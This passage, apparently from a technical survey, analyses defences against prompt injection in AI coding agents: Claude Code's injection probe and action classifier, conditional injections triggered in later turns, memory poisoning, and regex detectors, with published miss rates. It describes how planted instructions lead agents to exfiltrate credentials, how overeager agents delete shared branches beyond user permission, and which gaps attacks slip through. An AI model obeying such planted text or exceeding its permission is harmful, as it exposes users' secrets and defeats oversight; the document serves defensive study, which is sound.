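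Claude Code's auto mode has a gate on tool results and a check on actions, the same two places LlamaFirewall can cover. It differs from LlamaFirewall in that the gate only warns the agent, while the action check can stop a command.

### From a file read to a blocked command

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to get a project's tests running, and the agent opens a setup guide in the project folder. An attacker has added a line to the guide telling readers to send the project's passwords and keys to a web address for validation. Anthropic uses a similar example.

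The agent can open the file without approval. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page gives the order of the checks. Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. It then lets through most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. Most of the remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the action classifier.

A detector on Anthropic's servers scans the guide's text before it enters the agent's context. Anthropic calls this detector a prompt-injection probe but doesn't say in its accounts of auto mode what kind of backend the probe uses. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

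If the agent follows the planted line anyway, it proposes a command that would upload the keys. That command goes to the action classifier, an LLM judge that first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. In the first stage, the judge is told to lean towards blocking and gives a one-token answer. If the answer is to block, the same model reasons about the case in a second stage before deciding. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the server can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

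The prompt contains more than 20 default rules on what to block, including data theft, destructive commands and changes to security settings. It instructs the judge to assess what an action would do, even if the command looks harmless. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge has to consider the script's contents.

In this case the judge should block the upload, because the user never mentioned the address. The agent then receives the refusal as a tool result, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to bypass the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

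Because project edits are exempt, a planted instruction could make the agent write a harmful change into the project's code without the action classifier checking it. The default rules later cover part of this gap by blocking a commit or push of code that would send secrets elsewhere when it runs, but a less obvious flaw could still get through.

### What the action classifier doesn't receive

In the original design, the action classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes tool outputs and all of the agent's prose, including its descriptions of its own commands.

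Removing tool outputs keeps injected text from reaching the classifier directly. The line in the setup guide might lead the agent to treat the upload as routine, but the classifier never receives that line. It can judge the upload without it, because sending keys to an unknown address conflicts with the user's request regardless of why the agent tried it.

The agent may use its prose to argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user implicitly approved an upload earlier. Removing that prose from the classifier's input also stops the agent's reasoning from carrying hostile text to the classifier, which can still happen with LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck. A hijacked agent could still copy the attacker's words into the command itself, but this is a narrower route.

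Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. Adding tool outputs and the agent's prose made the classifier do worse on a test set of actions that went beyond the user's request. Given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

With this design, the classifier can't check where a value came from. Suppose the user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the running jobs, then tries to cancel one called `abc123`. The classifier receives the name but not the lookup result, so it can't determine whether the agent found the name in that result, guessed it or took it from a planted note. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for the protection against injected text.

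One current deletion rule deals with a related problem. The classifier blocks a command that would delete a folder identified only by a variable if it has not received the variable's value. The agent can retry with the full path written out, which shows the classifier what would be deleted but not why the agent chose that path.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier's inputs. According to the documentation, the classifier no longer receives read-only lookups but does receive `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks the state of the project and passes the result to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier also checks whether a destination for code is public, private or trusted.

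Such facts give the classifier more information without exposing it to whole documents. `CLAUDE.md` is riskier because an injection stored there could reach both the agent and the classifier meant to check the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists the file among the places where an injection can persist from one session to the next.

### Why a warning in one place and a block in the other

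A warning suits a coding agent because it leaves the file in place, and the agent may have good reason to read text that looks like an attack. For example, a developer working on an injection detector has test files full of such text. If the probe withheld those files, the agent couldn't help with the project.

A block on the action, unlike a warning, doesn't need the model's cooperation, since the software doesn't run the command.

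False blocks are more disruptive than false warnings, so Claude Code lets the agent continue after one. With the published FPR of 0.4%, and assuming independent errors, a session with 200 checked commands would have at least one false block with probability

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Anthropic reports that after a false block, the agent has to retry once and usually finds another way. If every block ended the session instead, long tasks would often fail unnecessarily.

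The action check also fails closed. If Anthropic's server is reviewing a session's actions and returns no verdict on one of them, Claude Code denies that action.

### Anthropic's recipe for other developers

For developers who build their own agents on its models, Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends a stricter tool-result gate, which withholds suspect text:

1. The application runs the tool but doesn't yet give the output to the agent.
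2. It sends the raw output to a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and asks whether the text contains instructions that try to redirect the assistant.
3. The small model returns one field, `injection_suspected`, with the value true or false.
4. If the value is false, the application passes the output to the agent. If it is true, the agent gets an error or a stripped summary, and the application may also tell the user.

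The fixed format lets ordinary code act on the verdict. It also limits the damage if an injection hijacks the small model, because the attacker can change the answer to false but can't use the field to send text to the agent. The small model is prompted to check only whether such instructions are present, not whether they would work.

Haiku 5.5 has its own safety classifiers and may refuse to process the text. Anthropic advises treating a refusal as a detected injection. This is safer, but it also flags harmless documents that trigger a refusal.

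The question in the sample prompt is about actions "the user did not request", but the template contains only the tool output, so the small model has to infer what the user wanted. If the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains payment instructions, the screen could easily misclassify them. A developer can fix this by adding the user's request to the prompt, as Liu did for the LLM judge. The screen also returns only true or false, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and can change the FPR only by changing the prompt or the model.

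Alongside the screen, Anthropic recommends that developers put third-party text only in tool results, label its source and encode it as JSON, a standard data format. The encoding stops an attacker from breaking out of the data field by closing a quotation mark or tag. Like prompt-shield's quoting, it still relies on the model to treat the field as data. Anthropic also recommends limiting the agent's access to secrets and running its tools in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach.

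The screening has to happen before the agent acts. Anthropic points out that once a poisoned tool output has led an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call. Screening every output adds delay, but Anthropic considers a small, fast model good enough.

### Work passed to a subagent

Claude Code can give part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. If the setup guide hijacks the main agent, the main agent might ask a subagent to upload the keys. The upload would look authorised in the subagent's context, so the action classifier checks the delegated task before the subagent starts and can block it.

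The subagent's own actions then go through the same checks as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, the report comes with a note telling the main agent to verify the work before relying on it.

This final review is less isolated from the attacker than the check on individual actions. The agent that writes the report may have read hostile text, so an attacker's wording could reach the classifier through the report.

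Anthropic also lists a growing risk that the main agent might trust a subagent's report more than a web page. A subagent can protect the main agent by reading an untrusted page and returning only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts those facts more because they came from the same system, an attacker who misleads the subagent benefits from that extra trust.

### How often the action classifier is wrong

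Anthropic published results from three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but does more than the user allowed, such as deleting shared branches after a vague request to clean up. Anthropic collected the 52 examples from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

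The second stage removes most of the false alarms, allowing about 810 of the roughly 850 harmless calls that the first stage would block. It also allows 39 of the 982 theft attempts that the first stage catches. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a tool people use all day, but the second stage allows a larger share of the overeager actions that the first stage catches.

The 17% figure is also uncertain because it represents only nine of 52 actions. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. Asking an agent to clean up a pull request, for example, doesn't clearly permit it to overwrite the project's history.

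These tests measure whether the classifier stops a dangerous action once an agent has proposed it. They don't measure the injection probe, and they don't directly measure resistance to injection. The overeager actions were the agent's own mistakes, and the theft attempts were synthetic and didn't require an agent to fall for hostile text first.

Later tests of the classifier gave broadly similar miss rates. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. Of these testers, 13.6% refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

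The safety company Apollo Research also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks placed in real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

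### Later evidence on the probe

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include figures that isolate the probe's effect. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table gives results for a stronger version of Shade against models that reason before answering.

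| Model | Attack success without the probe | With the probe | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

The probe helps, but it doesn't stop a persistent attacker. With the probe on, in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios, at least one of the 200 attempts still succeeded against every model. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task or try so many times.

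These are attack success rates for the whole system, so they don't give the probe's TPR. An attack can succeed because the probe misses it or because the model ignores the warning. The results also include no FPR, so they don't show how many harmless files the probe flags to achieve these reductions.

In tests where agents operated a computer through its screen, the probe made less difference for most models. The attack success rate was 0.07% for Fable 5.1 and 0.18% for Opus 5, with or without the probe.

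### Whether the two layers compound

Anthropic argues that the two layers compound, because an attack has to get past the probe and then produce an action that the classifier accepts. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic goes further and describes them as layers that "fail independently".

The difference matters for the arithmetic. If a warning always stopped the attack, the share of attacks that got through would be

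P(both miss) = P(probe misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the probe missed).

The second factor equals the classifier's ordinary miss rate only if the two checks fail independently. Suppose the probe misses 200 of 1,000 attacks and the classifier would miss 57 of the same 1,000. If the failures are independent, about 11 attacks would get past both. But if all 57 were among the probe's 200 misses, all 57 would get through, as many as with the classifier alone.

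The probe and the classifier are likely to be somewhat independent because the probe examines the incoming text and the classifier examines the proposed action. Unusual wording that fools the probe therefore doesn't reach the classifier.

However, an attack that resembles the user's task could fool both checks. If a setup guide tells the agent to install one more component, the instruction looks like ordinary documentation, and following it looks like ordinary setup work. An instruction to upload passwords would be easier to notice, both in the guide and as an action. LlamaFirewall's two scanners divide the work in the same way, and their failures overlapped somewhat.

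The Shade results suggest another overlap, between the attacks the probe catches and those the agent resists on its own. If the two were independent, the probe should reduce attack success by roughly the same proportion for every model, but the reduction ranges from 19% to 80%. Sonnet 5 resists most of the attacks without the probe, and the probe may miss the ones that still succeed. The warnings may also have less effect on Sonnet 5. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

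Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier for cybersecurity misuse, which sends suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger Shade test, it sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The misuse classifier had therefore made prompt injection more likely to succeed, and Anthropic acknowledges that it needs to improve how its classifiers interact.

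Measuring how the probe and the action classifier overlap would require running the same attacks with neither layer, with each one alone, and with both. Anthropic's coding tests compare no layers with the probe alone, and its browser tests compare no layers with both. In the July browser tests, auto mode reduced attack success from 31.5% to 0.08% against Opus 4.8 and from 29.7% to zero against Mythos 5. In September, attack success against Fable 5.1 fell from 2.64% to zero. These are strong results for the combination, but they don't show how much each layer contributed.

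A test by the company Trajectory Labs provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts.

Multiplying the published rates may understate how often attacks succeed overall. For Opus 5 under the stronger Shade attack, 18.21% × 5.7% gives an overall success rate of about 1%. But the classifier's 5.7% miss rate was measured on synthetic thefts, not on actions that hijacked agents proposed after an attack got past the probe. If the classifier missed 17% of those actions, the overall rate would be about 3%, and the true figure could be higher.

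### When the user supplies the instruction

In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an email that looked like a normal request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine, but one step was to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of it.

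This was a direct injection, because the hostile instruction arrived in the user's own message. A probe that scans tool outputs would have nothing to detect, and an action classifier that compares actions with the user's messages would find an explicit request for the theft. Both layers depend on the user's message being genuine, so they can fail together even if their other inputs differ.

*Ajar: Measuring Open Privilege in Agent Defenses* (2026) found something similar when testing auto mode from outside. The tests used instructions in the system prompt to make the agent propose particular calls, and auto mode allowed some and denied others. When the same instructions were in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call.

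By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions called hard denies, which includes sending code or secrets to outside services. The classifier is supposed to block these actions even when the user asks for them. This could stop a theft like the one in the exercise, but only if the classifier recognises the command as theft.

Anthropic's main answer is to restrict the environment. Network controls can block an upload regardless of what the user appears to want, and file restrictions can stop the agent from accessing credentials. The company describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Willison (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, based on an August finding by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported getting harmful code past auto mode in 80% of attempts.

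Restrictions can also fail. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network controls allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which Cowork needs to reach to work. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that checks each request's credentials as well as its destination, and rejects requests whose credentials don't belong to the user's session.

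## Conditional injections that take effect after the check

A tool-result gate usually checks each tool output once, as it arrives. An attacker can exploit this with an instruction that takes effect only when a later condition is met. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an explosive prompt and tests it against models, defences and commercial agents.

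A conditional injection combines a harmful instruction with a trigger, such as an everyday phrase from the user, a type of task or a date. The attacker controls only the retrieved text and can't observe the conversation, so the trigger has to be something likely to occur on its own.

### Two turns of one conversation

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails. One email contains an instruction to wait until the user makes an ordinary closing remark, then forward the mailbox to an outsider.

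In the first turn, the mail tool returns the emails and the gate checks them. If the gate finds nothing, the emails enter the context and the model writes the summary. The model makes no suspicious call, so an action check has nothing to flag either.

In the second turn, the user thanks the agent. The software then sends the model the whole context, including the emails, the summary and the new message. The condition is now met, so the model may call the tool that forwards mail.

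The only new text in the second turn is the user's message, which is harmless and comes from a trusted source. Szczepaniak and colleagues say the planted instruction has moved from the untrusted data channel into the trusted conversation history. The text itself stays in the same place and may still have its tool-output tags, but once it passes the gate, the software treats it as accepted and doesn't check it again.

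A gateway that rescans the full context at every step would examine the email again, but a detector that receives only the email's text would normally give the same verdict. It also needs the user's latest message to benefit from the second scan. An action check like Claude Code's has a better chance of catching the attack, because the user's closing remark doesn't ask the agent to forward anything.

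### Tests on seven models

Szczepaniak and colleagues built 896 pairs of attacks on AgentDojo tasks. The two attacks in a pair had the same goal, document and tools, but one told the agent to act at once and the other told it to act only when a condition was met. Both ran for the same two turns, and the user always supplied the trigger in the second turn. An attack counted as successful if the agent's harmful tool call ran in the simulated environment.

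| Model | Immediate | Conditional, all triggers | Conditional, closing remarks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The average success rate was 16.5% for conditional attacks and 2.4% for immediate ones. The extra turn doesn't explain the difference, since no immediate attack succeeded in the second turn. For Grok-4.20 and Llama 3.1 70B, about 99% or more of the successful conditional attacks had stayed inactive in the first turn. Llama 3.1 8B often acted too early, so its results partly reflect ordinary injection.

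Szczepaniak and colleagues' results suggest that a model can reliably refuse immediate instructions and still follow conditional ones. They draw the broader conclusion that the models that most reliably refuse immediate instructions are the most susceptible to conditional ones, but the Qwen models refused the immediate attacks just as reliably and rarely followed the conditional ones.

The rates also apply only when the trigger occurs. If only half of users ended a conversation with the expected phrase, Grok's rate would fall from 59.6% to about 30%.

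### A hardened model and nine products

Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to treat instructions in tool outputs as content, not commands. In a larger test of 2,002 pairs, immediate attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B and never against Meta-SecAlign-70B. The success rate of conditional attacks fell from 27.5% to 11.8%, and all the remaining successes came in the second turn.

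Szczepaniak and colleagues then trained the hardened model on 1,200 further examples of the two-turn attack. The attack's success rate fell to 9.6% after 50 training steps but rose to 10.4% after 150.

The researchers also tested nine commercial products, with 30 conditional and 30 immediate attacks on each. Eight were coding agents, including Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. For these, they planted the text in a repository's README file, asked the agent to download and read the files, and then sent a harmless message containing the trigger. An attack on a coding agent succeeded if planted secrets reached a server the researchers controlled. For the ninth product, Google Assistant, the harmful actions included deleting calendar events and controlling home devices.

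Conditional attacks succeeded in 43% of trials on Codex, 50% on Claude Code and 83% on Gemini CLI, with the other products in between. Immediate attacks succeeded in at most 3%. With only 30 trials, the true rate for Codex could be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Several products ran small, fast models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, so they might resist these attacks better with stronger models.

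### Existing detectors before and after retraining

Three existing detectors were also weak against conditional injections: the text classifiers PromptGuard 2 and PIGuard, and PIShield, which uses a language model's internal activations. Szczepaniak and colleagues first tested them on documents, then on tool outputs recorded while Llama 3.3 70B worked through AgentDojo tasks. They counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged any output in the run.

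The table uses thresholds aimed at a 1% false-positive rate. It includes DeFuse, the researchers' own detector, which they trained on conditional injections from the start.

| Detector | Injections caught in documents, as released | Attack success in agent runs, as released | Attack success after training on conditional injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.3% | – |
| PromptGuard 2 | 52.7% | 22.7% | 7.5% |
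| PIGuard | 40.5% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| DeFuse | – | – | 25.8% |

PIShield did worst on documents and best on agent runs, probably because recorded tool outputs look very different from the test documents. A developer therefore can't choose a detector from document tests alone. PIShield did poorly after retraining because the researchers retrained it on text cut off at 256 tokens and then ran it on much longer outputs.

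Retraining greatly improved PromptGuard 2 and PIGuard, so their main problem was a lack of suitable training examples. But at the default threshold, the retrained PromptGuard 2 flagged 47% of harmless Wikipedia passages, and the retrained PIGuard flagged 39%. PromptGuard 2 had flagged none of these passages after its first pass through the training data, and its overall score was only slightly lower then. A developer who chose the version with the best overall score would have missed the problem.

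The retrained classifiers still let 12.9% and 8.0% of immediate attacks succeed, while the hardened model stopped them all. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore recommend combining a detector with a hardened model.

### DeFuse and its false alarms

DeFuse works as a tool-result gate, after any ordinary injection filter. It divides the text into overlapping 15-word windows, each starting five words after the previous one. A small model turns each window into a list of numbers, which a linear classifier scores. The document's score is its highest window score, so DeFuse can also report where the suspect passage is.

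The training data consisted of 7,844 texts, half of them generated conditional injections and half ordinary emails from the Enron company archive. DeFuse takes 1.16 milliseconds per document on a laptop, compared with 31 for PromptGuard 2.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, DeFuse reduced attack success to 3.0%. The 25.8% in the table comes from a much stricter threshold. About 4.5% of harmless tool outputs received almost the maximum score, so the researchers couldn't set a threshold that flagged only 1% of them. Their procedure instead produced a threshold that flagged 0.1%, which let most attacks through. The 3.0% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 7.5% and 8.1% of the retrained classifiers.

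A false positive rate of 5% is high for an agent. At AgentDojo's average of 3.5 tool outputs per task, about 16% of harmless tasks would have at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

Long documents make this worse, as with any detector that scores a text in parts. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, DeFuse flagged 31% of harmless 100-word documents and all of the harmless 2,000-word ones. To flag a share α of harmless documents with N windows each, the false-positive rate per window has to be

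1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

To keep the false positive rate (FPR) for a whole document at 5%, the FPR per window must be about 0.23% for a document with 22 windows and 0.013% for one with 402, assuming windows are independent. A threshold set on emails to give a 5% FPR flagged 46% of full-length Wikipedia articles and 84% of government reports. A developer would need separate thresholds for documents of different lengths.

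New wording also lowers DeFuse's detection rate. When the test used phrases, triggers and instructions absent from the training data, DeFuse caught 88% of injections at an FPR of 4.7%. Szczepaniak and colleagues haven't tested it against an attacker who rewrites the condition to avoid detection.

### Injections that outlast the conversation

In these tests, the planted text only had to stay in the context for two turns. In a longer conversation, the software might cut or summarise it before the trigger occurs. An attacker has more time if the text is stored in saved memory.

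Besides `CLAUDE.md` files, Anthropic lists product memory, mounted workspaces and the state folders of scheduled agents as places where an injection can persist. Because the agent reloads the injection each time it starts, Anthropic expects classifiers that run at session startup to become more common.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked one poisoned tool output through five memory systems. After reading it, the agent continued with ordinary tasks in new sessions, where the attacker's text could reach it only through memory. Four of the systems stored some form of the attacker's instruction in at least 97% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts short facts from each session, stored it in 61%.

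The memory systems retrieved the stored instruction in 33–90% of later tasks, and the agent carried it out in 8–21%. When Yang and colleagues optimised the text for each system, the highest execution rate rose to 46%.

The agent sometimes saved new notes after retrieving or following the instruction, and those notes could also contain the instruction. An operator who deletes the original record may therefore leave copies behind.

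The later harm can be hard to notice. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saved a false rule about who should receive reimbursements. After the source document was gone, the agent wrote a complete expense summary that named the wrong recipient. Across four agent configurations, saved rules redirected 59–76% of later decisions. In about 56% of cases, the agent followed the rule, completed the task and showed no other sign of trouble. These rates count only attacks that the agent saved. The set-up task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which probably made it more willing to save and follow the rule.

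### Scanning at write, read and session start

A write-time scan needs to run only once per item, but a conditional instruction may look harmless at that point.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often poisoned memories changed an agent's later answers. A write-time consistency check reduced the rate from 45.4% to 4.8% for plainly harmful records, but only from 76.7% to 27.8% for records that depended on a later trigger. With the check in place, the rate was 22.5% when the attacker split the instruction across several records that each looked harmless.

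*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) goes further and argues that a dormant memory contains nothing for a write-time detector to find. DeFuse's results suggest that this claim is too strong when the text keeps its original wording, because a detector can recognise the condition itself. The argument is more convincing once the agent has rewritten the text as a note.

A read-time scan can examine several retrieved records and the current request together. When Gao and colleagues combined a write-time check with an anomaly filter and a retrieval step that favours reliable sources, the rate for triggered records fell to 14.2%.

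Scanning memories each time they are read repeats the same work and the same mistakes. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran both read-time and write-time scans on harmless conversations. The write-time detector blocked 0.4% of messages. The read-time detector dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, but the agent retrieved ten memories per question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit found a good reason for only two of 50 sampled drops.

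The drops caused no measurable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of two or three percentage points. The read-time scan added 3.0% to token use, and the write-time scan added 1.5%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to read-time scanning, because Bhowmik's detector received each memory without the question or the original message. The two detectors also used different prompts.

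A session-start scan of the files an agent loads automatically can catch changes that never passed through the agent's own memory tool. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found that outside content rarely made Claude Code or Codex overwrite its own instruction files, but that hostile text already in those files could affect current and later sessions. Such text can arrive when a user copies a configuration from a public repository. Cisco demonstrated an attack in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory files directly.

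The scan has to finish before the software uses any of the files. Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code vulnerabilities in which project files took effect before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In one, a settings file could run an attacker's command at startup. Anthropic fixed these by waiting to process project settings until the user accepts the trust prompt.

Instruction files are hard to scan because their legitimate content looks like a conditional injection. A normal `CLAUDE.md` might tell the agent to run the tests whenever it changes the code, so a detector like DeFuse could flag many legitimate files. A more practical approach is to save a fingerprint of the version the user last approved and examine only what has changed. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) reports that the agents it covers keep memory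 and configuration in plain files with no integrity check.

A session-start scan also misses files the agent opens and memories it retrieves later in the session. It works best combined with a write-time scan and with read-time scans of memories that could influence a payment, a message or another sensitive action.

Scheduled agents need the startup scan before every run. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes background runs that use the same saved files as the user's sessions but start from a software-generated prompt instead of a user message. A conditional injection could take effect during such a run while nobody is watching. With no new user request, an action check would also have to compare the proposed call with saved instructions that the attacker may have changed.

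### Source labels and what a summary loses

The source field in the detector interface is reliable at read time only if the software stored the source with the memory.

Suppose a web page recommends a payment procedure, and the agent saves a note that the user normally follows it. The suspicious wording is gone, and the note looks like a record of the user's habits. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, found that this kind of rewriting was common across six models. In one set of tests based on AgentDojo, only 8% of the attacks led to a harmful action, but 99% of the saved notes presented outside text as more authoritative than it was.

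A filter that looked for source information in the finished summary did not lower the attack success rate, because the summary no longer contained that information. Attacks succeeded 87% of the time in one set of synthetic tests and 100% in the other, with or without the filter.

Xu and colleagues therefore have the software, not the model, label the source before summarising. If a claim in a note draws on several sources, it gets the authority of the least trusted one. If the model writes "the user confirmed this" in the note, the label doesn't change. Before a tool call, a gate finds the memories that support its arguments and compares their labels with the call's risk. A note from a web page can support a search, but a purchase needs a recorded confirmation from the user.

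When the labels were correct, the gate blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in the tests and let nearly all user-confirmed actions run. This result follows largely from the design, since the gate blocks any high-risk action without a recorded confirmation. The tests also show that the software could match memories to tool calls well enough to avoid blocking most legitimate actions.

The labels have to be reliable. When 20% were missing, the gate still stopped every attack, but only 81% of legitimate actions succeeded. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

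A label also can't replace the original wording. If the software keeps the source passage or a link to a saved copy, a later detector can scan the attacker's text as well as the agent's summary, and an operator can rescan old memories after retraining a detector. The copy should stay outside the agent's context, or the agent could read the injection again.

Source labels are least useful for instruction files that a user copied from elsewhere. The software may record the user as the source, even though an attacker added a line the user never read.

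## Rule-based detection tested against an informed attacker

The main weakness of a rule-based detector is that an attacker who can read the rules knows what to avoid. prompt-shield is useful for measuring this because its rules are public and its developer has attacked some of them directly. Munirathinam assumes the attacker has the source code, the thresholds and the published test results, but not each installation's private data, such as its record of earlier attempts.

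### Patterns for known phrases

A regular expression describes a set of strings. For example, one expression could match any of five verbs followed within three words by "instructions" or "rules". The detector flags a text if any part of it matches. A single expression can cover dozens of phrasings, but it misses those that use a verb it doesn't include.

prompt-shield groups its expressions into detectors for different kinds of attack, such as overriding instructions or sending data to an outside address. The project also publishes new expressions in its signed feed. Munirathinam (2026), in *I built the first OSS federated threat-intel feed for LLM prompt injection*, describes the 56 that the feed held in July, each with an identifier, a severity, a source and a first-seen date.

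In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited the rule engine of their own system, CASCADE. The engine normalises characters, decodes common encodings and checks four versions of each text against 93 expressions. Matches add to a risk score from 0 to 100, but ordinary work words such as "debug" or "explain" can cancel weak signals. An attacker who knew this could add such words to an injection. On their test set of 5,000 texts, the rule engine alone flagged 6.05% of the harmless ones.

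### Results on 8,276 attacks

Munirathinam switched off prompt-shield's more elaborate detectors and ran only its regular expressions on three sets of attacks that nobody had used to design the expressions. The first set uses templates by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), not the Liu who wrote the detector study described earlier. The second comes from Garak, NVIDIA's vulnerability scanner. The third is InjecAgent, with and without its stock sentence telling the agent to ignore earlier instructions.

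| Test set | Attacks | Caught overall | Caught with override words | Caught among subtle injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Jia and colleagues | 200 | 64.0% | 100% | 40% |
| Garak | 5,968 | 55.2% | 79–80% | 12–75% |
| InjecAgent | 2,108 | 85.2% | 100% | 38.8% |

Override words tell the model to ignore its existing instructions. A subtle injection contains none and reads like an ordinary request. Munirathinam concludes that pattern matching levels off at 35–45% on subtle injections.

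Individual results vary more than that. In Garak, the detectors caught 75% of instructions hidden in CVs but as few as 12% of those hidden among facts. The 40% figure also rests on few examples. The Liu templates combine eight harmless texts with five planted instructions, and the rules caught exactly 16 of the 40 combinations for each of the three subtle templates. They would produce this result if they always recognised two of the five instructions and never the other three.

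The overall detection rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Half of the InjecAgent cases contain the stock override sentence, and excluding them lowers the rate from 85.2% to 70.4%. Garak includes 512 attempts to elicit toxic text, which the input rules aren't meant to catch. Excluding those raises the detection rate on Garak to 60.4%.

The detectors caught all 1,088 of InjecAgent's data-theft cases, with or without override words. According to prompt-shield's project page, the detectors responsible include one for personal data such as email addresses. An instruction to send data to an attacker may well contain an email address, but so do many harmless tool outputs.

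These tests included only eight harmless prompts, too few to show how often the rules flag harmless text. In Munirathinam's other tests, the rules flagged 17 of 35 attacker goals and 11 of 97 ordinary user requests from AgentDojo's task descriptions, an FPR of 11.3%. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, they flagged 25.0% of the harmful tasks and 31.8% of the harmless ones. AgentHarm isn't an injection benchmark, so the result on its harmful tasks is weak evidence about detection, but the rate on its harmless tasks suggests that ordinary administrative requests often resemble attacks.

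In all these tests, a text counted as caught if the engine blocked it, flagged it or gave it a risk score of at least 0.5. The choice of what to count can change the figures a lot. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested CASCADE's larger pipeline, its false positive rate was 11.70% if referrals to a human counted as positives and 1.51% if only refusals did.

How many attacks a set of rules catches depends on how attackers phrase their instructions. The rules in prompt-shield caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which most entries used direct override phrases. They caught only one of 60 attacks in a public test set from the company deepset, which contains many paraphrases.

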